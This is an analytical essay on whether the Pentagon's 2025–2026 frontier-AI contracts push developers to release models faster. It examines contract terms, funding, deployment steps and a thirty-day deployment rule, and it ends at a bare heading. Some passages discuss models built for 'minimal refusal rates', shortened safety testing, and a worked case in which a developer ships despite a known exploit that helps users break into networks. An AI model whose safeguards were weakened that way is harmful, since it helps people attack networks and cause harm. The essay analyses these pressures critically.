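# Do Defense Contracts Push Frontier AI Developers to Release Faster?

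## The 2025 agreements and the steps from a trained model to military use

In June and July 2025 the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. All four are "frontier developers", companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each agreement allows the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million on experimental AI tools for combat, intelligence and office work. People disagree about how such contracts affect developers. Some expect a large and impatient customer to make them release models sooner, add autonomous features earlier and cut testing short. Others think the money is too small next to commercial sales to change release dates, and a few expect military work to bring extra testing. The question is hard to settle because the Pentagon has blacked out much of the contract paperwork. The companies were also already competing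 for commercial customers, so a fast release after July 2025 is weak evidence on its own that the contracts sped it up.

### The awards

OpenAI's agreement came first, taking effect on June 16, 2025. It was with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes and buys AI across the armed forces. OpenAI (2025) announced it the same day as a pilot program and gave mostly administrative examples: health care for service members and their families, program and purchasing data, and "proactive cyber defense". In its award notice, the Pentagon described the work more broadly, as prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". According to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, a CDAO official said OpenAI would "prototype agentic workflows", which neither announcement had mentioned.

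On July 14, 2025, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI and restated OpenAI's. Each of the four has a $200 million ceiling and is meant to "develop agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". In Google's announcement, Kelly (2025) also described the company's award as a "$200 million-ceiling contract".

"Agentic" means that the software acts as well as writes. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* gives the example of a holiday, in which a generative model can draft the itinerary, while an agentic one can book the hotel with your credit card. A "workflow" is an application built around a model, often one already on sale. CDAO's announcement does not include an order for a new general-purpose model or a deadline for releasing one to the public.

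The agreements run for two years, although the Pentagon's notices estimated completion in July 2026. The start and end dates come from HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal contract data. OpenAI's agreement, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, runs from June 16, 2025 to June 15, 2027, after an amendment added a year to the original term. Google's and Anthropic's, HigherGov's *HQ08832590013* and *HQ08832590014*, both run from July 15, 2025 to July 14, 2027. The next entry in the series, HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*, has the same dates and terms but lists a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC and doesn't mention xAI. It is almost certainly xAI's, because CDAO announced four awards and the other three entries name the other three developers.

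More of the paperwork came out in September 2026, when The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on more than 400 pages it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. (The article dates all four signings to July 2025, but the contract record and OpenAI's announcement put OpenAI's in June.) The documents show that the Pentagon later added deliverables to the agreements, though it redacted the descriptions of those deliverables. They also show that the prototypes became the basis for tools now running on classified networks. So the 2025 documents don't cover everything the developers have since agreed to do.

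### What a prototype agreement commits the Pentagon to

The records list all four awards as "other transaction" agreements for prototypes. The award numbers confirm this, because under Pentagon rules a "9" in the ninth position marks an other transaction, and all four numbers have it. Some trade press coverage has instead described the awards as indefinite-delivery contracts, an ordinary procurement type under which an agency places orders over time.

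Prototype other transaction agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing, according to DAU's *Prototype Other Transactions*, a guide from the university that trains Pentagon procurement staff. The parties can negotiate payment milestones and intellectual property much more freely than in an ordinary contract, and the usual cost-accounting requirements mostly do not apply. The governing statute, U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, defines prototype projects broadly enough to include a "pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". That covers a chatbot company adapting an existing product for a military office. If the Pentagon expects a project to cost between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must first state in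 writing that this form of agreement is essential to the project's success.

A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, and an obligation is the sum it has legally committed to pay so far. When the Pentagon signed each agreement, it obligated $1,999,998, or one percent of the announced $200 million ceiling. The four ceilings add up to the $800 million that appeared in headlines, but Breaking Defense pointed out that the Pentagon would reach that total only by exercising every option on every contract, which it had not promised to do. A developer deciding in July 2025 how hard to work for the Pentagon had a commitment of about $2 million and a chance at much more.

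Part of that chance comes after the prototype, because the statute lets the Pentagon give a developer a follow-on production contract without a new competition. The Pentagon must have chosen the developer competitively for the prototype, and the developer must have "successfully completed" it. The records list all four awards as competed. For a project to count as successfully completed, DAU explains, an official must find in writing that it met its key technical goals, satisfied the success measures in the agreement, or produced an unusually good result. The official can make that finding for one part of a project while other parts are still under way.

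This gives a developer a reason to finish a working military prototype quickly, since production money can follow as soon as an official signs off. It's a much weaker reason to release the next public model sooner. If the prototype works on a model that customers can already buy, the developer loses nothing by keeping its public release schedule. The incentive would affect that schedule only if the prototype needed an ability that the developer's released models lacked.

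### From training to a military network

A new model goes through roughly nine steps before a soldier or an analyst can use it. The developer controls the first five, and the Pentagon is involved in the rest.

The developer first trains the model on a very large body of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse certain requests. A customer can influence training by asking for particular abilities or supplying data that show where the model falls short. The 2025 agreements create an opportunity for this influence. Among many other tasks, they provide for Pentagon briefings on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies", as quoted by The Intercept. The quoted passage connects military needs with release but sets no date.

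Next, in pre-release testing, the developer checks the finished model for dangerous abilities (such as helping to build weapons or break into computers), for misbehavior such as deceiving users, and for safeguards that a determined person could get around. Pressure for speed could do the most harm at this step, because shortened testing doesn't show in the product. A customer can apply that pressure only if it knows a model is coming. Government customers may well know, since OpenAI offers them "insight into what's coming next" as part of its government service. The government can also test models itself at this stage. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions voluntary testing run by the National Security Agency under an executive order of June 2026.

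The release decision comes next. Each of these developers has a safety framework, a set of published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before release, and senior staff compare the test results with those rules. They have some discretion, because results are often ambiguous and a company can rewrite its own framework. A customer could argue at this point that national security requires the model now. The developer normally publishes a system card alongside the release, which describes what it tested and what it found. The card seldom delays a launch, but a hurried developer can publish one with little detail or publish it late, and outsiders can see both. Public release, the fifth step, is when ordinary customers get access.

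The first step on the government side is hosting the model. Officials generally can't put sensitive material into a public chatbot, so the developer or a cloud company must install the model in data centers that meet federal security standards. Google, for example, says its Gemini for Government service has "FedRAMP High" authorization, TechRound reported. FedRAMP is the government-wide program that checks the security of cloud services, and High is its strictest level.

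A system also needs a separate security approval, called an authorization to operate, before it may run on a particular government network. An official reviews the evidence and accepts the remaining risk on the government's behalf. Google Cloud, describing a program that helps smaller software firms through this process, calls access to the technology "only half the battle" and says the other half is meeting the security standards for deploying it. The approval covers the system's security, while the Pentagon's own test and evaluation covers whether the model gives reliable answers for a military task, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

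The Pentagon sets security requirements for a cloud service by its impact level, which reflects how sensitive the service's data is. Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts even though it is not secret. GenAI.mil, the internal portal through which Pentagon staff use commercial models, provides access at level 5 and above, according to a press release summarized in a Fudan University analysis. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret. The German broadcaster DW puts level 7 at secret as well, while other reports treat it as top secret.

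The last step is military deployment, when staff can use the model on one of these networks. It can come long after both the contract and the public release. ChatGPT has been public since November 2022, and OpenAI signed with CDAO in June 2025. Oliverio (2026) reported in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* that a military version opened on GenAI.mil for work with controlled unclassified information only on August 31, 2026, more than fourteen months after the agreement. GenAI.mil is only one route, though. When CDAO announced the awards, it was already supplying many recent commercial models through an Army service and inside data platforms such as Maven Smart System, so some staff had access without these agreements.

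The model the military uses may also differ from the public one. OpenAI offers "custom models for national security" on a limited basis, and a customer can press for changes in how such a model behaves. A contract document in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the phrase is in the contract they signed; OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed it in a draft and that the company rejected it. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed the document as final, then withdrew that confirmation. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for weaker safeguards in a military version. That is a kind of pressure, but it doesn't directly affect when the public version is released.

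The Pentagon can speed up the steps from hosting onward by itself, by putting more staff on approvals or accepting more risk, and the developer need not change its public models. The January 2026 directive that the latest models be deployable within 30 days of public release (the thirty-day rule) applies to these steps. To speed up the steps before public release, the Pentagon can only ask the developer, offer money or threaten to take its business elsewhere.

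### Four meanings of "deployment speed pressure"

Arguments about these contracts often run together four different effects, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for another.

The most obvious effect a defense contract could have is earlier public release, meaning that ordinary customers get a model sooner than they would have without the contract. The best evidence would be internal, such as a launch schedule that moved after a Pentagon request, or a message in which an executive gives a military deadline as the reason for a release date. Shorter intervals between a developer's models after July 2025 would be much weaker evidence. If the interval fell from six months to four, but competition would have shortened it to four anyway, the contract had no effect on timing.

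A shorter gap between public release and military deployment is far easier to measure. It takes two dates for each model and a note of which network the second date refers to, since a model may reach level 5 networks months before level 6. The gap can shrink without any change in public release dates. Much of the public worry about speed is about this gap. In a July 2026 letter to the defense secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) called "the speed with which the Department is integrating AI" alarming, given how little the Pentagon had disclosed about testing and safeguards. Her concern was how fast the military adopts models, which doesn't depend on whether any developer has changed a release date. The baseline for comparison is how long a new model took to reach the Pentagon through older routes, such as the Army's service, before the agreements.

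Military demand could lead developers to add agentic features, which let a model carry out multi-step tasks, sooner than they otherwise would. Good evidence of this would be a feature that appeared in a government product before the commercial one, or records of engineers moving from other work to meet a Pentagon request. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* describes a command that has been building AI agents for cyber roles since April 2026, with humans checking all of their work. Such use shows only that there is demand, because the abilities behind those agents might have existed by then anyway, for software companies and banks.

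The fourth meaning is less testing before release. Outsiders can look for system cards that omit evaluations included in earlier ones, shorter testing periods, outside testers who got access late or not at all, and frameworks that a developer loosened shortly before a launch. Any of these would show a decline, but commercial rivalry could cause all of them. Linking the decline to a defense contract requires more evidence, such as a cut that affected only the models a military customer was waiting for. Lawsuits may eventually bring out internal records with such evidence. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices in November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast, and OpenAI called the suit unfair. Military work could also lead a developer to run tests that it would otherwise have skipped.

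All four effects are differences between what happened and what would have happened without the contract, and nobody can observe the latter. The usual substitute is a similar company that did not get the contract, but such a company is hard to find because the Pentagon signed with four leading developers within about a month. Meta was not among them, but its business is quite different. Anthropic is probably a more useful comparison, because it had an agreement and then lost its standing with the Pentagon in March 2026, while its three rivals expanded their agreements. If defense contracts speed up releases by much, Anthropic's releases should have slowed relative to its rivals' from then on. This test is rough, since a company that loses one large customer may hurry to win others.

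### Chronology, June 2025 to December 2026

- **June 16, 2025:** OpenAI's prototype agreement with CDAO takes effect.
- **July 14, 2025:** CDAO announces the awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI.
- **December 2025:** The Pentagon launches GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini as the first model, by the account in Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*.
- **January 12, 2026:** The Pentagon publishes its AI Acceleration Strategy.
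- **February 2026:** xAI and OpenAI agree to put their models on classified networks; OpenAI signs its amendment on February 27.
- **March 3, 2026:** After a dispute over limits on military use, the defense secretary bars Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain, a date given in Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).
- **May 1, 2026:** The Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies for networks at impact levels 6 and 7, in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The list includes OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI) and leaves out Anthropic.
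- **August 31, 2026:** Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini on GenAI.mil, as Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported.
- **September 25, 2026:** A federal appeals court upholds Anthropic's exclusion under one statute, a month after a California court rejected it under another. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, which still exposed contractors to legal risk in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).
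- **December 3, 2026:** White House officials meet OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceX and other signers of a voluntary AI accord. The companies agree to hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by December 31, as described in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

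## The case that defense contracts hasten releases

Most critics of speed in military AI are criticizing the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, criticized the 2025 awards soon after the Pentagon announced them. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she said that test and evaluation usually takes much longer than the Pentagon had spent on the four contracts. She also doubted that the commercial models would meet the standards for systems that support critical military work, and she saw a recent cut to the Pentagon's testing office as one sign of a push for "much faster AI adoption". Adoption is the Pentagon's part of the process, and CDAO said the awards were meant to speed it up. Khlaaf did not say that the awards had led OpenAI or Google to launch a model sooner.

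Her later criticism, which the AI Now Institute reposted, is about the developers. Under the 2025 agreements, the companies forecast the risks of their own coming products, which Khlaaf calls a conflict of interest. She says the forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have stressed risks that suit the companies. If she is right, the Pentagon learns about a new model's dangers mainly from the company that wants to sell it, and is badly placed to ask for a delay. This criticism is more relevant to release dates, though she doesn't draw that conclusion herself.

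Other critics want more transparency. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's earlier AI center, told DefenseScoop that he was happy for staff to experiment with the models but wanted more openness about testing before anyone used them in operations. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that helped The Intercept sue for the contracts, wants the public to know how the Pentagon uses the technology and under what constraints. The Brennan Center for Justice (2026), a law and policy institute at New York University, published a report on military AI in March. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) cited it on how AI can cut the time the military needs to find and strike a target. A military could gain that speed in combat with a model that was already a year old.

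Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge, comes closest to saying that the Pentagon shapes what developers do. She told The Intercept that engineers are "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. But she was talking about what they build and didn't mention when they release it.

None of these people claims in these statements that a defense contract made a developer release a model early. One can still build a serious case for that claim from the Pentagon's AI strategy and the text of the agreements.

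### The January 2026 memorandum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the strategy in a six-page memorandum to the Pentagon's senior leaders and military commanders, dated January 9 (Department of War, 2026). All of its orders are to Pentagon officials, and developers appear only as the vendors those officials buy from. Contractors were also reading it. *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Lee, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a note on a government-contracts law blog, describes that month's announcements as emphasizing rapid deployment and as an opening for technology companies new to defense work.

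Hegseth assumes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He wants officials to treat adoption rates and cycle time (roughly, how long a change takes to reach its users) as "decisive variables". He also says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

Hegseth doesn't define alignment. In AI research the word means that a system does what its developers and users intend, so imperfect alignment would include a model that deceives its operator or pursues the wrong goal. It can also mean agreement between departments, and a defense secretary who is impatient with bureaucracy might well have meant that. The first reading seems more likely in a passage about AI. A buyer who cares about alignment can slow a launch by refusing models with known faults. On the first reading, Hegseth has told his staff not to do this,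 which removes a possible restraint on hasty releases. Removing a restraint is a weaker influence than pushing developers to release faster, and it matters only if they expected the Pentagon to be a demanding customer.

Hegseth's next instruction requires CDAO to measure how fast each of seven "pace-setting projects" deploys AI and to report the figures to the deputy secretary every month. The projects include GenAI.mil and two programs for AI agents. Each also had to show a first result to its military users within six months, by July 9, 2026, and CDAO ranks a wider group of projects by "speed and impact". Officials whose superiors judge them on speed every month will press their suppliers. They can most easily ask for help with their own part of the work, such as engineers to install a model or documents for its security approval. Hegseth didn't ask for any measure of how soon developers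 release new models.

The thirty-day rule is in a paragraph on "AI model parity", where Hegseth writes that the Pentagon can't work with models that are "months or years old". He orders CDAO to arrange deliveries with AI vendors so that the military can deploy their latest models "within 30 days of public release", and makes this "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition".

The criterion is limited in three ways. It applies to future purchases, and the four prototype agreements were already about six months old, so a developer's reason to comply was the next contract. It is also not the only primary criterion. Hegseth gives the same rank to benchmarks of "model objectivity", by which he means truthful answers without ideological tuning, and CDAO had 90 days to write them. A vendor could be quick and still lose on objectivity. Finally, the clock starts at public release,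 and the developer chooses that date.

Hegseth next orders what he calls a wartime approach to "blockers". He tells officials to remove obstacles in data sharing, authorizations to operate, test and evaluation, contracting and hiring, and tells offices to accept one another's security approvals more readily. The under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, is to run a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board could shorten or remove the Pentagon's own checks that now take months. But it has no authority over a developer's pre-release testing, because that testing follows the company's own safety framework, which the Pentagon never required.

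Hegseth also gave another under secretary 180 days, until July 8, 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's contracts for AI services. This language concerns what the military may do with a model after getting it. It could shorten the time between release and military use if officials no longer had to negotiate limits with each company, but those negotiations seem to have continued. The agreements of May 2026 were for "lawful operational use", and on the day the Pentagon announced them Michael told CNBC that guardrails were still "negotiable" with all the companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026).

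### Counting the thirty days

The main objection to using this memorandum as evidence about release dates is that a developer can't miss the thirty-day deadline before releasing the model. The deadline puts direct pressure on the people who install, approve and test the model for military use.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on August 20, tests it for eight weeks and plans to release it on October 15. Suppose also that hosting, security approval and the Pentagon's test and evaluation take 75 days in total. If those steps start on the day of release, the model is ready for the military on December 29, 45 days after the November 14 deadline. The developer could respond in several ways.

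| Developer's plan | Government work starts | Public release | Thirty-day deadline | Ready for military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start government work at release | October 15 | October 15 | November 14 | December 29 |
| Cut two weeks of testing | October 1 | October 1 | October 31 | December 15 |
| Start government work during testing | August 31 | October 15 | November 14 | November 14 |
| Start it three weeks later and delay the release | September 20 | November 4 | December 4 | December 4 |

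If the developer cuts two weeks of testing, the military gets the model two weeks sooner, but the deadline also comes two weeks sooner, so the developer is still 45 days late. To meet the rule, it has to start the government work while it is still testing the model, or delay the public release until the government version is nearly ready. Taken literally, the rule gives a developer with slow government work a small reason to release later.

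Few companies would keep a finished product from paying customers for that reason. Most would start the government work early, which is how the rule could affect testing. Suppose that on October 1, with two weeks of testing to go, testers find that a simple trick gets the model to help users break into computer networks. The fix takes three weeks, which moves the public release to November 5 and the deadline to December 5. If the government work can continue with the corrected model, the developer still meets the rule and the delay does it no harm with the Pentagon.

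But suppose the fix changes the model so much that officials have to restart their 75 days on October 22, when the corrected version exists. The model would then be ready for the military on January 5, a month late. If the developer had called the problem minor and released on October 15 as planned, it would have met the deadline. In this case the rule does count against safety, because the company does better on a procurement criterion if it leaves a known fault in place. It could fix the fault and still meet the deadline by delaying the public release until December 6, but it would lose another month of commercial sales.

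How often this would happen depends on how much work officials repeat when a model changes. They probably repeat little in most cases, because a security approval covers the system that hosts the model, and Hegseth wants the Pentagon to be able to take frequent model updates. The pressure would be greatest for a company's first model on a new network, when there is no earlier approval to build on.

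Defense contracts might also hasten releases by discouraging staged ones. Developers sometimes give a new model to a small group of customers first, to find problems before everyone has it. Hegseth doesn't define "public release", so a developer that opened a model to selected customers on October 15 and to everyone on November 15 couldn't be sure whether its deadline was November 14 or December 15. It might drop the limited stage to avoid the question, and lose a useful safety step. But it would be easier to make the Pentagon one of the selected customers, and a company seems unlikely to redesign its launches before asking CDAO which date counts.

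The rule also doesn't require developers to release new models more often. A developer whose newest model is a year old complies as long as the military can use that model. Hegseth's complaint about old models would still hurt it, because officials comparing suppliers would see that a rival had a newer one. That pressure comes from competition between suppliers, and a developer would feel it even without the rule.

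The Pentagon also may not move at the pace Hegseth ordered. ChatGPT opened on GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026, nearly eight months after his memorandum. This is an imperfect test of the rule, which covers each new model rather than a product's first appearance on one portal. Still, a developer that saw this gap would have learned that the Pentagon's own steps were a more likely cause of delay than the developer's release schedule.

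### What the developers agreed to

The agreements involve the Pentagon more directly in the developers' decisions than the memorandum does. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has posted the released documents online, many of them heavily redacted, and The Intercept has quoted the main provisions.

All four agreements have a section on information sharing. Besides the briefings meant to inform "development / release", the developers may receive the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI and sets of test questions based on military tasks. "Development / release" is the phrase in the documents that best supports the argument that contracts hasten releases, but a company can listen to a briefing and change nothing, and "release" might mean delivery to the Pentagon as easily as a public launch. One can fairly conclude that the drafters thought military needs should have some bearing on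 when or how developers release technology, and that four companies signed the agreements.

The developers give information in return. They brief the Pentagon on how their models perform, on "likely future" uses and on where they expect the technology to go, so each party has a fair idea of the other's plans. An office that hears in the spring about a better model due in the autumn can plan a project around it, and the developer then knows that a delay will cause trouble for a customer. An informal deadline could arise this way without any contract clause setting one, which would make it hard to detect. The risk-forecasting provisions have the same effect, because the companies are supposed to warn the Pentagon about risks from "subsequent near-term frontier AI models or features", and they can hardly do that without discussing unreleased models. An official who heard an alarming forecast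 could ask a company to delay a release as well as to hurry it.

All four agreements also express the hope that this exchange will lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for work such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This wording covers the models themselves, not just the tools built on them, so if developers took it literally, military experience would feed into the same models that ordinary customers use.

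OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026 goes further, with a clause that The Intercept says places OpenAI engineers inside the military to help staff set up and use its system. They may work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. An embedded engineer can see a model fail on a real task and tell colleagues the same day. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent classified-network contracts, so it isn't clear whether they also embed engineers.

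Payment terms could also encourage haste. The Pentagon described OpenAI's award as a "fixed amount" agreement, in a notice that HigherGov reproduces. A company working for a fixed sum saves money by finishing early, and if it is paid at milestones, it also gets the money sooner. However, the sums on record are tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. When the Pentagon extended the agreement to June 2027, HigherGov's figure for its potential value rose by one dollar, to $1,999,999. None of the provisions that The Intercept quotes makes a public release a condition of payment. One of the redacted deliverables that the Pentagon added later might do so, but there is no evidence of this, and it would be unusual for a military buyer to pay for a public release.

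### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

One disputed document, numbered P00003, is an updated version of OpenAI's agreement. Under it, OpenAI was to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", among other work. The document defines these as models "designed for national security use cases" that have "minimal refusal rates". The public version of ChatGPT, for example, refused a request from The Intercept to help rank targets for drone strikes. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal rates" probably means a model with few safeguards or none.

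OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that they agreed to this. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the Pentagon removed the wording after the company objected, and Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase isn't in "any active" contract with OpenAI.

There is some reason to doubt this account. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. A separate document, which both parties signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version, P00003. The Justice Department lawyer changed position within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI has given The Intercept the version they say is correct. The February 27 contract update has the same heading about mission models, but the Pentagon redacted all the text under it.

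The denials could still be true. The parties revised the contract several times in one month, so the records office could easily have sent out the wrong version, and the paper signed on February 6 might refer to a later text of P00003 with the phrase removed. Outsiders can't tell until the Pentagon releases the final version.

The dispute has limited bearing on whether defense contracts hasten releases. If the clause was real, OpenAI would have been making a separate model for the Pentagon, with its own refinement and tests. That might take staff away from the public model and slow it down. It might also let the Pentagon have a new model before the public does, since part of the work before a launch is training the model to refuse the right things, and a version that seldom refuses needs less of that training. Neither effect would bring the public release forward. If OpenAI's account is correct,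 the episode is slight evidence against the case for haste, because a developer turned down something the Pentagon wanted and still got the contract three weeks later.

### How rivalry, follow-on work and feedback could move a date

The thirty-day rule puts little direct pressure on release dates, so the case depends on less formal ways a customer can hurry a supplier. Rivalry between suppliers is the most promising of these.

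The Pentagon made it clear early that no developer would be its only supplier. The day after it announced OpenAI's award, a CDAO official said that more partnerships with frontier AI companies were on the way, DefenseScoop reported. After the dispute with Anthropic, having several suppliers became a policy. Michael told CNBC in May 2026 that relying on a single company would have been irresponsible. When that company didn't want to work on the Pentagon's terms, he said, "we went out and made sure that we had multiple different providers", according to Newsmax.

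Hegseth's memorandum makes those suppliers easier to swap. He orders program managers to buy systems with "modular" designs, so that another company can replace one part without help from the original contractor. He also wants officials to measure how much people use each AI system and how it affects their missions, and to base future funding mainly on those measures. GenAI.mil offers Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, so staff can try the same task on each. If most people move to whichever model is newest and best, a developer whose next model is two months behind a rival's will lose users and, under Hegseth's plan, should lose money too. That gives it a reason to launch sooner and to consider shortening its testing. Because military use would follow the public release, the developer would have to release to everyone sooner to win Pentagon users sooner. Unlike the thirty-day rule, Hegseth's plan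 would therefore reward an earlier public release.

The logic appears sound, but the effect may be small. These companies already lose customers when a rival's model is better, and they have far more customers outside the Pentagon than in it. Military rivalry adds to that pressure only if it is unusually intense or the prize is unusually large. Developers can also compete for the Pentagon's business in ways other than speed. Michael's remark that the companies take different views on guardrails suggests that one way is to accept looser limits on military use. Having several suppliers also makes the Pentagon more patient with each of them. If the military depended on one developer and its next model was late, officials would have good reason to press for it. With three developers on the network, officials can use another's model while they wait.

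A prototype can lead to a production contract without a new competition, which makes it more valuable to the company. Rivalry adds a reason to finish it early, before another company's model becomes the standard tool and staff get used to it. The link to an early public release is weak, because it requires a prototype that depends on an unreleased ability, such as an agent that can work on a task for days without losing track. Even then, the company can delay the prototype, release the new model early to everyone, or give the Pentagon a special version while it continues testing the public one. The special version would secure the contract without exposing millions of ordinary users to a half-tested product, and OpenAI already offers the government custom models. A company would choose the early public launch only if a separate version was too expensive to maintain.

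The follow-on agreements themselves were certainly made in haste. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the company's February deal for classified networks "definitely rushed". He was referring to the negotiation, which ended within days of Anthropic's refusal to sign, and a rushed contract can cover models that have been on sale for months. The deal does show that OpenAI's leadership would change its timetable for this customer when a rival's place became available. It is harder to say whether it would do the same with a model launch, because a launch involves most of the company rather than just lawyers and a few executives.

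Military feedback is the last of these routes and the hardest to connect with faster releases. Suppose the Pentagon gives a developer test questions on intelligence analysis, and the developer's current model does badly on them. Engineers working with military units report similar failures. The developer trains its next model on that kind of task, and the Pentagon takes a particular interest in that model because it includes a fix the Pentagon asked for. Officials will want to know when it's coming and may ask often. A project manager who has promised it for a certain month may then feel pressure to release it on time, even when testing runs over.

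Still, this work takes time. A developer that is ready to launch a model in September may keep training it until November if it finds that the model still fails a third of the Pentagon's questions, especially if a rival has just done better on them.

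## The case that the contracts add revenue and change little else

The Pentagon seems to have paid the developers very little, which is one reason to doubt that defense contracts hasten releases. Hardly anyone has made the full argument in public. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* probably comes closest. He contrasted the small sum obligated to OpenAI with the $200 million in the headlines. He also cited a report that Anthropic's projected annual revenue grew from $9 billion to $19 billion between the end of 2025 and March 2026, while the company was falling out with the Pentagon. But he was complaining about secrecy in procurement, and he drew no conclusion about release dates.

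The argument has to be built from the record, and its strongest version is roughly that a developer launches a model early when it expects to gain more than it risks. The Pentagon pays too little to affect that decision, while a company that launches late can lose far more to commercial rivals. The military also mostly uses models that ordinary customers already have, so it is seldom waiting for a launch. On this view, a developer would have released the same models on the same days without the contracts and earned slightly less revenue.

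### What the Pentagon has paid

The Pentagon obligated about $2 million under each agreement at signing, and there is little sign of more. On March 31, 2026, HigherGov listed one dollar more for OpenAI and marked the agreement as fully funded. That was a month after the amendment that opened classified networks to OpenAI's models, so either the Pentagon was paying for that work some other way, it was getting the work for almost nothing, or the entry was out of date. HigherGov last updated its entries for the other three developers in August 2025, before any of the 2026 expansions, so they wouldn't show later payments.

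OpenAI earned more from US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists a one-year agreement from October 2025 with the full $3.5 million obligated at once. The description is "AI platform training", which probably means teaching staff to use OpenAI's tools. Such training seems unlikely to affect when OpenAI releases a model.

In August 2025 GSA, the agency that negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced that any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1. Because the price was fixed, OpenAI could not earn more under that offer by releasing a better model sooner.

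Under the next offer, which GSA expected to take effect on October 1, 2026, agencies pay for each token (the small pieces of text that a model processes) at half the normal price for 27 months, with no minimum order or spending commitment. OpenAI can therefore earn more government money as soon as staff start using a better model, and it can lose them to a competitor if that model is late. This gives OpenAI slightly more reason to care about timing than the $1 offer did.

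The amounts would still be modest. GSA says its AI deals with all vendors combined have expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. If each employee's use of ChatGPT brought OpenAI $10 a month, the company would earn $420 million a year, or about $8 million a week, which is around one percent of its current revenue.

### Sales that these records miss

Some military revenue doesn't show up in these records. Other transaction agreements don't appear on USASpending.gov, the public site for tracking federal spending. Poulson found that viewing the Cyber Command entry in the official database now requires a government login.

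Developers can also sell through cloud companies, and when they do, the public record names the cloud company and its order. The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a Pentagon contract for cloud services, has a ceiling of $9 billion. According to AFCEA's *Google Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Contract*, the Pentagon obligated no money when it signed and does so one order at a time. Google's orders include one for $3.7 million, listed in HigherGov's *HC105023D0002 W519TC25FA214*, and a Navy order for up to $6.8 million over three years and four months, listed in HigherGov's *HC105023D0002-HC105025F0041*. The public record doesn't show how much of that money, if any, pays for Gemini.

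Anthropic's Claude reached the military partly through Palantir, a data company. Poulson reports that Claude was the language model in Palantir's Maven Smart System during the war with Iran that began in February 2026. The Pentagon buys Maven from Palantir, and what Palantir pays Anthropic is a private matter between the two companies.

Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that contracts with government agencies bring in less than one percent of its annual revenue, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. This supports the view that government work is a sideline, but less than one percent could still be a large sum. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and one percent of a year at that pace is $680 million, more than three times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. The Pentagon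 had also excluded the company in March, which would have lowered the share, and sales through Palantir may not count as government contracts.

Still, the missing sales would have to be very large to change the comparison with commercial revenue. Pentagon work would have to bring in $500 million a quarter, two and a half times the whole contract ceiling, to make up even 5 percent of OpenAI's recent sales.

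### The comparison with commercial revenue

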